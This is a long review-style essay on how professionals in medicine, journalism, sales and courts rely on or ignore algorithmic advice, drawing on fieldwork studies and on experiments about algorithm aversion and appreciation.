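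A useful test is whether the advice would have changed if the software had produced something different. At Duke it would have, because a different card led to a different call. For a Dutch officer in the last role it often would not have, and he used the prediction as cover for his own view. UCHealth's nurses are in between, since an alert determines which patient they look at and they decide what happens next.

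Substitution isn't necessarily bad for the public. An intelligence officer who knows a district may choose better than an algorithm that learned from old crime reports. But in the Dutch case the officers' colleagues could hardly tell whether they had chosen better, because they credited the results to the software. At Duke the physician at least knew that the caller was a nurse who had read the chart, and could question her. The Dutch case is closer to Virginia's pretrial scores than to Duke in this respect.

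### Software that drafts clinical notes

More recently, hospitals have begun to use software that typically records a consultation, converts the speech to text and drafts a note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Rework is part of this design, since the clinician, whom the tool is supposed to relieve, cannot properly sign the note without checking it.

Duke's reviewers now ask about tools of this kind, as the head of its evaluation programme puts it, "does it actually reduce workload without introducing errors?" According to Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, they do not proceed if the answers are unclear or the tool creates more risk than benefit. Reducing workload and avoiding errors conflict, because a clinician saves the most time by signing the draft unread and saves less the more carefully she checks it. Records of editing time have the same weakness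 as the log of clicks in the radiology departments, because a short edit may result from a good draft or a careless reader.

She can check the draft against her memory of the consultation, whereas the paediatric radiologist could not test a bone age. That advantage shrinks if she leaves the notes until the evening, after twenty other patients. She may still notice an invented symptom then, but an omission is harder to spot because nothing on the page points to it.

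The Dutch police officers replaced the software's judgment with their own, but the reverse could also happen. When a clinician accepts a draft's choice of what to include, the software's selection determines what the record treats as important in the consultation, and the next doctor to open it will read that choice as the clinician's. Hospitals could keep the drafts and compare them with the signed notes to see what clinicians changed, but somebody would need to have sat in on the consultation to know what they missed.

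## The view that ignored tools still change the work

Some fieldworkers argue that tools change even the work of people who ignore them, because others around them pay attention to the tools. A reporter who never opens the traffic dashboard may have an editor who plans the day from it. An employee who only pretends to follow a model's advice may help convince the company that the model works. If so, a professional who says that a tool makes no difference may be right that it hasn't changed her own habits but overlook its effect on her job.

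### The same figures in New York and Paris

Christin's *Metrics at Work* seeks to explain why writers fixated on traffic figures at a Paris news website, which she calls La Place, but not at one in New York, which she calls The Notebook. In a review of the book titled *Angèle Christin*, Møller Hartley (2020) points out that the two sites had similar data infrastructures, so the software can't explain why writers kept their distance from the figures more easily in New York.

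Christin's explanation starts from how journalism developed in each country. She uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that journalists work between two poles, the esteem of other journalists and commercial success. French and American journalists had come to define their independence from the commercial pole differently, and this shaped what a click meant to them. The New York journalists saw their public as a segmented commodity, largely irrelevant to them. A writer who sees readers this way can treat a low click count as a fact about the market.

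French journalists found that harder. According to an essay on the book in the Sydney Review of Books, they saw clicks as a symbol of their relevance in public life, which matters in a profession with a historic civic role. A Paris writer whose article drew few readers could conclude that she had failed in her civic role as well as commercially. Her editors used the figures as a "guiding pulse" but felt responsible for publishing important stories regardless of traffic.

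Christin also describes different kinds of power in the two newsrooms. She calls New York's bureaucratic, meaning that formal roles settled who decided what. Editors there were responsible for traffic, so writers could leave it to them. She describes the Paris newsroom in terms of disciplinary power, a concept from the philosopher Michel Foucault in which people monitor themselves. It was less hierarchical, so writers had fewer superiors to tell them how they were doing and more reason to check their traffic numbers.

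The New York writers' indifference is therefore weak evidence of how far traffic shaped the site. Editors' decisions would still affect a writer through what they asked her to cover or where they placed her story. Christin also found that metrics reinforced a division between fast and slow journalism, which showed in job titles, the layout of the newsroom and the design of the website. That division applied even to someone who had never opened the dashboard.

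Møller Hartley found the ethnography convincing but objected that the analysis shows path dependency, the persistence of older patterns, more than change. She also thought the book left open how the two ways of reading metrics led to different journalism. Her first objection is a problem for the view that ignored tools change the work, since a tool that strengthens existing patterns leaves little difference to observe. The clearest change in the book is that both newsrooms increasingly relied on clicks to judge stories. Møller Hartley traces that to the financial difficulties of online journalism from 2008 on, which would have pushed managers in that direction with or without a live dashboard.

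### A dashboard designed for sceptical customers

Between 2011 and 2015, Petre interviewed and observed people at Chartbeat, which makes the dashboards, and at two newsrooms that used them, Gawker Media and *The New York Times*. Chartbeat had to sell traffic figures to journalists who trusted their own news judgment and might not like what the figures showed. *The Traffic Factories* (Tow Center, 2015) describes how the company expressed deference to journalistic judgment, sheltered its clients from bad news and gave them opportunities to celebrate good news.

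A journalist who uses such a product can believe that she decides what is news and still check the figures all afternoon. Petre's later book, *All the News That's Fit to Click* (2021), takes this further. *The Chartbeat Needle and the Damage Done*, an admiring newsletter essay from Accept All Changes, credits her with explaining how Chartbeat drew journalists into a game of producing more traffic every day.

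Petre found that journalists often could not say what the figures meant. A reader count is easy to read, but it doesn't show why a story did well or whether the site should run another like it. One journalist told her, "We're looking at these numbers all the time, but thinking about them completely irrationally". If a manager had asked this journalist whether metrics guided the newsroom's decisions, the answer might well have been "no", but a log of screen time would have suggested that they did.

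Traffic figures strongly affected journalists' feelings. Petre lists excitement, anxiety, self-doubt, triumph, competition and demoralisation, and she advised managers to consider how the data affects their staff as well as their stories. Similarly, a writer who avoided the figures told Christin that looking at them was stressful. But her stress is only weak evidence that the figures changed her articles, because a person can find a number upsetting and still write what she would have written anyway.

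Metrics changed whom people at Gawker saw as rivals. The sociologist Herbert Gans, who observed American news magazines and television networks in an earlier period, had described them going to great lengths to beat one another to stories. According to the Tow Center's *The Experience of Working at Gawker*, staff competed mostly with Gawker's other sites, even those covering entirely different subjects, because metrics were so prevalent in the newsroom. The same measure could be used to compare a gossip site with a technology site. A writer who didn't care about her own ranking would still have had colleagues who cared about theirs.

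*The New York Times* restricted access to its metrics, and managers disclosed selected figures when it suited them. Petre treats this as a management tool and describes a "black market for data" in the newsroom. An editor who wants more stories of a certain kind can mention that the last one did well and leave out the one that did badly, and a reporter without access can't check.

At least some journalists at *The Times* wanted metrics badly enough to get them on the black market. Yet metrics seemed most peripheral there, which a visitor might have attributed to the journalists' independence. Restricting access may have limited how often people looked at the data, but it also gave the editors who held it an advantage over everyone else. Like the discretion that Brayne and Christin saw moving out of sight, the influence of metrics was hard to see unless an observer knew whom to watch.

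### Salespeople who pretended

Stella Pachidi, Hans Berends, Samer Faraj and Marleen Huysman studied the sales department of a large telecommunications company for two years. In *Make Way for the Algorithms* (2020), they conclude that staff who pretended to use an analytics model helped to bring about its full adoption. The staff eventually lost their jobs.

The department had 100 account managers who sold to other businesses. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), they had spent years taking their contacts to lunches and sporting events and keeping track of their family lives. The company then brought in data scientists, who were unfamiliar with selling and used large sets of past data to build algorithms that identified what customers might need. An account manager might expect a sale because a client had mentioned a new office over lunch, while a data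 scientist would expect one because similar companies had bought the same product.

Pachidi and her co-authors say that the two groups had different regimes of knowing, meaning different shared answers about what is worth knowing in an organisation, how people should find it out, and who has the authority to decide. In the old regime, all three answers were based on the account manager's relationship with the client. The model threatened the account managers' authority as well as their methods, because if knowledge of a customer came from data, that authority would pass to whoever understood the data.

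The account managers said they were using the model to find sales opportunities but carried on as before, without openly refusing. The study calls this symbolic conformity. It resembles the foot-dragging described earlier in newsrooms and courts, except that the managers also falsely claimed to be using the tool. Researchers generally regard symbolic conformity as a safety valve that lets people keep their own ways of working while giving management the appearance of compliance it wants, much as Meyer and Rowan described.

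But the data scientists also hid from management that the account managers were making little use of the model, and said the new approach was a great success, which the study calls symbolic advocacy. They could hardly have said this if the account managers had been complaining that the model was useless instead of pretending to use it. The announcements in turn made it harder for the account managers to admit that they had not been using it.

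Suppose the model lists 20 customers as likely to buy, and an account manager phones only the three he had already planned to call. One of them buys. He reports that he worked from the list, and the data scientists credit the sale to the model. Both accounts are convenient for the people who give them. To the manager above them, it looks as if the model finds customers and the sales force is content to use it. After this happens a few times, nothing in the company's records suggests that the account manager's own knowledge led to the sales.

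Management then adopted the model fully, and predictions from data replaced personal contact as the accepted way of knowing a customer. This left the company with little reason to keep the account managers, whose expertise was personal contact, and they became redundant. The study warns managers about making radical changes "without any real evidence" that the new ways of knowing work better than the old ones.

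This outcome differs from decoupling because people hid the gap between official and actual practice so well that it eventually closed in the tool's favour. The Dutch intelligence officers who replaced crime predictions with their own judgment strengthened the software's reputation in a similar way, although they did not lose their jobs over it.

### What the pretence looked like

*Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) looks more closely at how sales staff at a telecommunications company reported their work, drawing on 77 interviews and 85 hours of observation over 24 months. It examines the customer database rather than the predictive model, but Pachidi's doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), studies the staff's displays in such systems together with their symbolic adoption of analytics.

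Account managers had to record every sales opportunity in the database. The system multiplied its value by a percentage that rose as the sale came closer, from 20% for a "suspect" to 100% for a customer, with a "lead" at 40%. A lead worth a million euros therefore added €400,000 to the forecast, and managers and specialists hoping for a share of the bonus would start calling. One account manager said that if he entered €100,000 instead, the forecast rose by only €40,000 and nobody asked about it. He could correct the figure when the offer was ready.

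Other entries were too high. The company expected a lead for every type of product with every customer, and the system listed the gaps, known as white spots, for the sales manager to ask about. If a customer clearly had no interest in a product, an account manager could get "off the hook", as one of them put it, by entering a lead for one euro, which the software counted as real.

These tricks took up staff time, because staff kept the true figures in their own spreadsheets or handwritten notes while maintaining a separate set of records for head office. One account manager said the database showed a huge amount of incoming money, little of which turned out to be real. The false records made the department's forecasts less accurate, and would do the same to any model trained on them.

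The account managers did use the database, however, to prepare for calls and to remember when contracts expired. Invoices and signed orders also gave their own managers a figure that was hard to fake. The account managers misreported mainly where an honest entry would have brought questions or interference. They probably treated the predictive model similarly, telling their managers whatever would keep them from interfering, but *Playing the Numbers Game* doesn't show this.

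### Generative AI ahead of the rules

Staff get traffic dashboards and sales models through their managers, but they can get generative AI, software that writes or summarises on request, on their own. A journalist can open a public chatbot in a browser without asking anyone. This may have reversed the old gap between adoption and use, with staff now using tools that their organisation has not adopted.

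Several surveys suggest that ignored tools still change the work. Digiday reports a 2025 survey by Trint, which sells transcription software, in which 42.3% of journalists said they used generative AI tools their company had not licensed. Media Minute's *Tools Without Rules* cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey in which 81% of journalists used AI for work and 79.3% of newsrooms had no established policy on it. Guy Abramo's *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (2026) covers a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists by Cision, which sells public relations software. About a fifth said they did not use AI, down from a third a year earlier.

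These figures show that use has spread faster than rules, but not that journalists are breaking rules. A reporter in a newsroom without a policy has no rule to break, and a company that hasn't licensed a tool may not mind people using it. Trint and Cision also sell to the people they survey, and those who answer a software company's questions about AI probably use it more than their colleagues do. Only 17% of Trint's respondents considered "shadow AI", the use of tools without company approval, a challenge for newsrooms. This could mean that it does little harm, or that many of them were doing it.

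A better way to find the gap between journalists' use of AI and their newsrooms' is to ask the same people about both. *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and Their Newsrooms* did this with a broadly representative sample of 1,004 UK journalists, who described their own use and how deeply their main newsroom had integrated AI. Comparing each person's two answers would show whether they were ahead of their newsroom or behind it. But journalists who hide their use from their editors may also hide it from a survey.

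Resistance hasn't disappeared either. *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026) reports on a survey of newsrooms in 86 countries, in which 52% of respondents named "cultural resistance or scepticism" as the biggest barrier to wider use of AI. Press Gazette published the article in association with FT Strategies, a consultancy that has an interest in newsrooms wanting help with adoption. Still, the finding is compatible with the others. A reporter may use a chatbot she chose herself to transcribe an interview but object strongly when her company wants software to write articles, and her managers would see only the objection.

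The account managers in the telecommunications case claimed to use software that they ignored. Some journalists may be doing the reverse, using software that they do not mention. The consequences for colleagues could be similar. If an editor doesn't know that two reporters produce their summaries with a chatbot, she may take their speed as normal and expect it of a third who writes his own. *Shadow AI in Journalism*, a Polish article that defines shadow AI to cover undisclosed as well as unauthorised use, focuses instead on the users, arguing that covert use weakens journalists' sense of control over what they publish.

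Official limits are also becoming harder to keep. All the industry figures consulted for *The use of artificial intelligence in journalism* (2026), a report by the NCTJ, the British training council for journalists, said there were things their newsrooms would not use AI for. Some ruled it out where originality mattered most, and others did not want it to create content. The report found that these limits became less clear in practice, partly because of pressure in the newsroom and partly because AI was part of every stage of the work. A reporter who refuses to use AI may still receive a transcript, an archive search or a headline suggestion that software produced, and she may not know it. A tool can therefore affect her work even though she has decided to ignore it.

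Some organisations try to control use through the tools themselves. NCTJ describes bespoke newsroom software with built-in restrictions on the company's archive and on which sources journalists can consult, and notes that its cost is a problem. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* describes a chatbot for migrants run by Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States. The chatbot draws only on selected official sources and the organisation's own journalism. Staff evaluate it every fortnight, and the vendor also runs automated tests. Such checks don't rely on people reporting how they use the tool, but they cover only tools that the organisation knows about. Human oversight was under pressure in almost every newsroom in the Reuters Institute's interviews.

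Surveys and interviews like these record what journalists are willing to say, so they are worse than observation at detecting the quiet influence that Christin and Petre described. They also go out of date quickly. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, notes that policy lags behind the technology and that research moves more slowly than policy. A newsroom that had no rules when it was surveyed may have them now. The evidence supports a partial reversal at most. Private use is ahead of the rules in many newsrooms, but open resistance to company projects continues.

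### Would managers have done it anyway?

Managers often want the change before they buy the software. A news site that is losing money will probably look for popular stories, and a company that wants to cut its sales budget may look for a reason to employ fewer salespeople. The tool is then the means or the excuse, and the same change might have happened without it.

An advantage of the telecommunications study is that the researchers followed the department for two years and saw the order of events. The account managers' pretence came first, followed by the claims of success, the full adoption and the redundancies. The researchers called the result an "empirical surprise", so they probably weren't looking for it. But they studied one company and had no similar department where staff had refused openly. Open refusal might have led management to drop the model, or it might have led to the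 same redundancies sooner, with the staff's obstinacy as the stated reason.

The study's own warning about evidence complicates its explanation. If management was prepared to reorganise sales without real evidence that the model worked better, it may not have needed the account managers' pretence either. Internal documents could help settle this. If the board had budgeted for fewer account managers before the first reports of success, the pretence probably mattered little. If the proposals for full adoption cited the staff's use of the model as a reason, the study's explanation would be much stronger.

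Pennsylvania's sentencing tool is a rough contrast. Judges ignored it too, but the Sentencing Commission kept its own count of reports, so nobody could easily have claimed that the tool was working. Hidden non-use may endanger professionals mainly where somebody gains from reporting success and nobody measures the result independently.

Christin found that similar software had different effects in New York and Paris, so the software alone did not determine them. But both newsrooms had metrics and were short of money, so comparing them can't show what either would have been like without the metrics. To show that, a researcher would need a company that gave its desks access at different times, for reasons unrelated to how the desks were doing, and would then compare the stories each desk ran before and after. The restrictions at *The Times* come close to this, but managers chose which metrics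 to disclose, presumably not at random.

Petre's study of Gawker offers evidence that is harder to attribute to management. She concluded that changing a metrics-driven culture can be as difficult as changing a legacy one. If staff keep chasing traffic after their managers have asked them to care about something else, the managers' wishes can't be the explanation. Even this isn't conclusive, because a company that asks for quality while still selling advertising by traffic gives its staff conflicting instructions, and they may have followed the one that brought in money.

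Workload can explain even unofficial use of AI, which looks like the best case for a tool's own influence because nobody ordered it. Abramo describes journalists working in smaller teams with overloaded inboxes, and a reporter who turns to a chatbot because she has twice as many stories to file is responding to her workload. To separate the tool's influence from the workload's, a researcher would have to compare the articles of reporters with the same quota, some with the chatbot and some without.

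## The view that ignoring algorithmic advice is usually a mistake

While fieldworkers mostly ask why professionals set tools aside, many psychologists and economists ask whether those professionals would have decided better by following the advice. They usually answer yes, citing comparisons of experts with statistical formulas, which go back to the 1920s, and experiments in which people lost money by rejecting good advice.

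### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Burgess. He scored each offender by counting favourable and unfavourable facts from a list of 21, such as age, type of crime and earlier offences. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of.

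In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading their files, seeing their personality tests and interviewing them. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. When the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954, about 20 studies had compared experts with formulas in this way. By Grove and Meehl's later count, the experts hadn't beaten the formula in any of them.

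William Grove searched for every comparison of experts' and formulas' predictions about health or human behaviour published in English since the 1920s, and found 136. He counted a study as a win for either side only if the gap in accuracy was at least about as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and 64 were ties. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

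In most of these 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. The extra information seldom gave them an advantage, and their years of experience made little difference either. This matters for the radiologist who has seen earlier images and the judge who knows about a gun, because each has a fact that the software lacks.

However, the formulas tied with the experts as often as they beat them. Grove and Meehl thought that a tie should count in the formula's favour because a formula costs less than an expert. The lower cost is a good reason to replace experts, but it matters less where a hospital pays a radiologist to read every scan anyway. The studies also compared experts working alone with formulas working alone, whereas a professional with an advisory tool sees the tool's result before deciding. Grove and Meehl had little patience with colleagues who said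 they used both methods. When the two disagree about a patient or prisoner, somebody has to settle on one prediction, and on this record the formula's is the better choice.

### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

If formulas predict better, people who want accurate predictions should choose them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether seeing a formula at work makes people less willing to use it. In their first study, 361 people in a business school laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

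The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions with the correct answers. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on the next ten applicants, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

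The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by nearly 27, and betting on the model would have earned $1.78 instead of $1.38. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing their own mistakes did not discourage participants from betting on themselves in the same way.

Four further studies had similar results. In one, 1,036 people recruited online ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. The model's error was about half theirs, but seeing its results made them less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's predictions and a person's, and the model did better for 610 (83%). As a group, those 610 were among the least likely to choose the model.

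The effect was not always large. Among participants in the airline study who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% bet on it if they had not seen its results and 55% if they had. Most people in both groups made the better choice by betting on the model, so what the researchers called algorithm aversion made people less likely to use it but did not lead most of them to refuse it.

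Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the shift to lost confidence in the model. In the first study, people who had seen only the model's results rated their confidence in it at 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Confidence in their own predictions hardly differed between the groups. Participants may also have expected too much of the model. In the airline study, those who had seen no results thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six right.

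This could explain some of what fieldworkers saw. A breast radiologist who has watched the software mark old scars all morning, a mistake she would not make, may trust it less than its overall record deserves. But the experiment's participants had to accept all of the model's next ten predictions or none, whereas she can accept one mark and ignore the next, and that difference probably matters a great deal.

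*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up paper, cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that used them made fewer forecasting errors, but this may be because better-run firms are more likely both to buy forecasting software and to forecast well.

### How far people move toward advice

Asking people to choose between their own judgment and a model's is a crude test, because most people who take advice move only part of the way towards it. Laboratory researchers therefore ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. They calculate the weight on advice by dividing the change from the first to the final estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

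Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, and the man weighed 164. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and settled on 148 after reading the advice would have moved 5 of a possible 20 pounds, giving a weight on advice of 0.25. Her final guess would have been 16 pounds off, compared with 11 if she had moved halfway and 1 if she had accepted the advice fully.

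She could not have known that the advice was so good. But someone who can't tell whose estimate is better should usually move about halfway toward the advice, because the error of the averaged estimate is never larger than the average error of the two. Researchers therefore use a weight of 0.5 as the benchmark for advice from one other person. In practice, people move only 30–35% of the way.

Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice of 163 pounds came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. When other participants forecast the chart positions of songs, the weights were 0.37 and 0.21. Even for predictions of whether one stranger would find another attractive, they were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers called this greater reliance on algorithmic advice "algorithm appreciation". They also asked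 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction study, and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

These findings and Dietvorst's are compatible. Logg's participants received no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, and people in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no results also tended to favour the model or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues also found that people prefer their own opinions to other people's. When asked whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

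In the last experiment, Logg and colleagues gave the weight-guessing task and three forecasting questions to 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly government employees or contractors, and to 301 members of the public. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and those who received algorithmic advice made less accurate forecasts than members of the public who received the same advice.

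The professionals discounted human advice too, so overconfidence describes them better than aversion to algorithms. The accuracy result also rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was poor. That question was whether a North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016. The advice put the chance at 12%, and sanctions followed on 29 December. A forecaster who started at 40% and moved halfway toward the advice would have ended at 26%, further from the truth than if she had ignored it. Good advice still improves accuracy over many questions, but giving advice a high weight shouldn't count as a success in itself.

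### Reliance that helps and reliance that harms

Many professional judgments, such as whether to call a patient back, are choices rather than numbers. For these, researchers can use a switching rate, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the software's answer. To tell whether the switching was justified, researchers also need to know how often people who were wrong switch when the software is right, and how often people who were right keep their answer when the software is wrong.

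In an invented example, two radiologists each read the same 100 mammograms and then see the software's results. Each disagrees with the software on 20 cases, of which the software is right in 8 and the radiologist in 12.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Switched when the software was right | 5 of 8 (63%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Held firm when the software was wrong | 11 of 12 (92%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
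| Net change in correct verdicts | 4 more | 2 fewer |

B would have done better without the tool, although a manager who looked only at the switching rate would think that B made better use of it. If the software had been right in 16 of the 20 disagreements, a radiologist who switched every time would have gained 16 correct verdicts and lost 4. The value of switching therefore depends on how often the software is right when the two disagree, which its overall accuracy does not show. Software that is right 90% of the time will be wrong in most of its disagreements with a radiologist who is right 95% of the time.

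Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten data sets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest, and some participants were medical specialists. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it was right and contradicted a person's first answer, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it was wrong and the person had been right, the person kept their answer in 80% of cases.

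A rough calculation from their averages shows that people would have done better by always switching to the AI's answer. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. People gained about seven correct answers by switching and lost between two and three, a net gain of about four or five. Had they switched every time, they would have gained 21 and lost 13, a net gain of about eight. When they kept their own answer against the AI's advice, they were right only about 43% of the time. This is probably the most direct support for the view that ignoring advice is usually a mistake, although people who overruled the AI were wrong only slightly more often than right.

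Berger and colleagues found that people both used the advice too little and were poor at telling good advice from bad. Rather than recommend that people simply defer to the AI, they propose that the person and the AI judge each case separately and that a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. In their simulations from the same data, this was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. However, it requires a second person in 22–49% of cases, and a busy breast department might not have one to spare.

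Their data also bear on whether explanations would help professionals, which the radiology fieldwork could not settle. In the data set of expert dermatologists, people who received explanations with the AI's advice did no better than those who received only the advice.

### What the pooled experiments show

Recent meta-analyses do not support a general aversion to algorithms. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for a judgment tailored to the individual. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as an example of a task for which people tend to prefer AI.

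The Pennsylvania judges who found formulas impersonal would see sentencing as a task that needs tailoring. Bone age is harder for the theory to explain, because assessing it seems to need no tailoring, yet the paediatric radiologists mostly kept their own figures. The theory still fits if the radiologists did not think the software was more capable than they were. But then it depends on what people believe about a tool, and those beliefs may be mistaken.

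Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion of 0.21 among consumers. They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Neither meta-analysis focuses on professionals who must answer for their decisions, whereas a consumer may lose nothing by preferring a human adviser.

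People who prefer AI advice don't necessarily decide well with it. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), the combination did not, on average, beat the better of the two working alone, although results varied by task. Berger and colleagues cite the same research team for the finding that people tend to make better decisions with AI advice than without it.

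These results are a problem for hospitals and courts that bought a tool expecting the expert and the software to correct each other's mistakes. If the software is better, an expert who decides after hearing its advice will usually do worse than the software alone. If the expert is better, the advice may add nothing, in which case ignoring it does no harm. The behavioural scientists' conclusion is therefore strongest for tools that are clearly more accurate than the people they advise. Those are also the cases where leaving the decision to a person, in law or in a hospital, most needs a justification other than accuracy.

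### What the view predicts

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) argue in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that unaided judgment is worse than professionals think. They describe a study in which New Jersey judges recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. The correlation with what happened over the next 20 years was about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This may be partly because reoffending is hard for anyone to predict, but judges' inconsistency is harder to excuse. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points above the strictest fifth. Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, a result that would not change the score from a points table.

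Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that some tools were no more accurate than the judges they were meant to correct, and that others produced racially unequal results. They blame the people who built and bought these tools, and think an algorithm is easier to fix than a judge. They also concede that judges have information the software lacks and aims that its data do not record. Their argument therefore applies to well-built tools, and a judge who receives a score usually cannot tell whether it came from one.

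This view implies that professionals should form their own judgment first, then move toward a well-tested tool's answer more often than they feel inclined to. They should depart from it only when they know something important that the tool leaves out, and should be wary of how often they think they do. In Dr D's disagreement with the bone-age software, this would probably have meant reporting a bone age of about nine.

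The view also predicts that experienced professionals will discount algorithmic advice more than beginners do, and that people will give up on tools they have seen fail. The radiology fieldwork gives mixed support. Its two published accounts conflict on seniority, and chest radiologists kept consulting software they had seen make mistakes.

Pennsylvania's judges ignored a tool whose mistakes they had never seen, which is evidence against algorithm aversion as the reason for non-use. It is not evidence against the claim that non-use is a mistake, because ignoring a good score can lead to a worse decision whatever the judge's reason. Evidence against that claim would have to come from outcomes. The clearest would be professionals who were right more than half the time when they overruled the tool, as judges' recorded overrides may show, or a tool that performed well in its developers' tests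 but poorly on local patients. Even a count of right and wrong answers would not be enough if some mistakes are much worse than others. If a breast radiologist overrules the software ten times and finds one cancer, she has been wrong nine times, but most patients would probably want her to keep doing it.

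## Do experiments and fieldwork measure the same thing?

Psychologists and fieldworkers both report that people ignore algorithms, but they often mean different things. In the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg and their colleagues, a person ignored an algorithm by betting on her own predictions, or by keeping her first estimate after reading the advice. In the fieldwork, a person might never open the tool, glance at its result and move on, or change the score before anyone else saw it. Conditions at work also differ from those in the laboratory in ways that can raise or lower measured reliance.

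### How a department differs from a laboratory

In most advice experiments, participants see the advice before they can enter a final answer. Professionals may have to click to see it, and may choose not to. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) cites studies that found low adoption of AI decision support in medicine, and another that found clinicians relied too much on it when it was wrong. Both can be true, because adoption is measured over all cases and over-reliance only over cases in which clinicians saw the advice. If clinicians moved halfway toward the advice whenever they saw it but opened the tool in only one case out of five, an experiment would measure their weight on advice as 0.5, but the average over all their cases would be 0.1.

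Clinicians who can choose when to open a tool probably open it for the cases they are unsure about, where advice is most likely to change their minds. An experiment that also shows them advice on easy cases could therefore find that they give it less weight than they do at work. Few studies of medical tools report how often people looked at the advice. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found usage rates in only six, ranging from 45% to 89% of eligible cases. Those rates are probably higher than is typical, since the owners of a tool that goes unused have little reason to publish a study of it.

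A participant who follows bad advice in an experiment may lose a small bonus, whereas a caseworker may have to explain why nobody visited a child who later died. Having to defend the decision in her own words could make her reluctant to rely on a number she cannot explain, but she may also fear blame for departing from it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which child-protection teams in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. One team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision not to investigate "because of the score".

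The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on a report on average, with a range of one to 40 minutes. They spent about three of those minutes on the family's history and four and a half on the new report, whereas participants in experiments usually have only a few facts to read. Lack of time led some of Esthappan's judges to use the score but led breast radiologists to skip the software's marks. The effect of time pressure probably depends on whether accepting the advice is quicker than dismissing it.

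Many of Dietvorst's participants saw the right answer after each prediction, which is how they noticed the model's mistakes. Child-protection staff get much less feedback. Douglas County's score estimates the chance that the authorities will take a child from home within two years. By the time anyone knows the outcome, the team has dealt with many other reports, and it may never hear again about a family it decided not to visit. People who never see a tool's mistakes have little reason to turn against it or to start trusting it.

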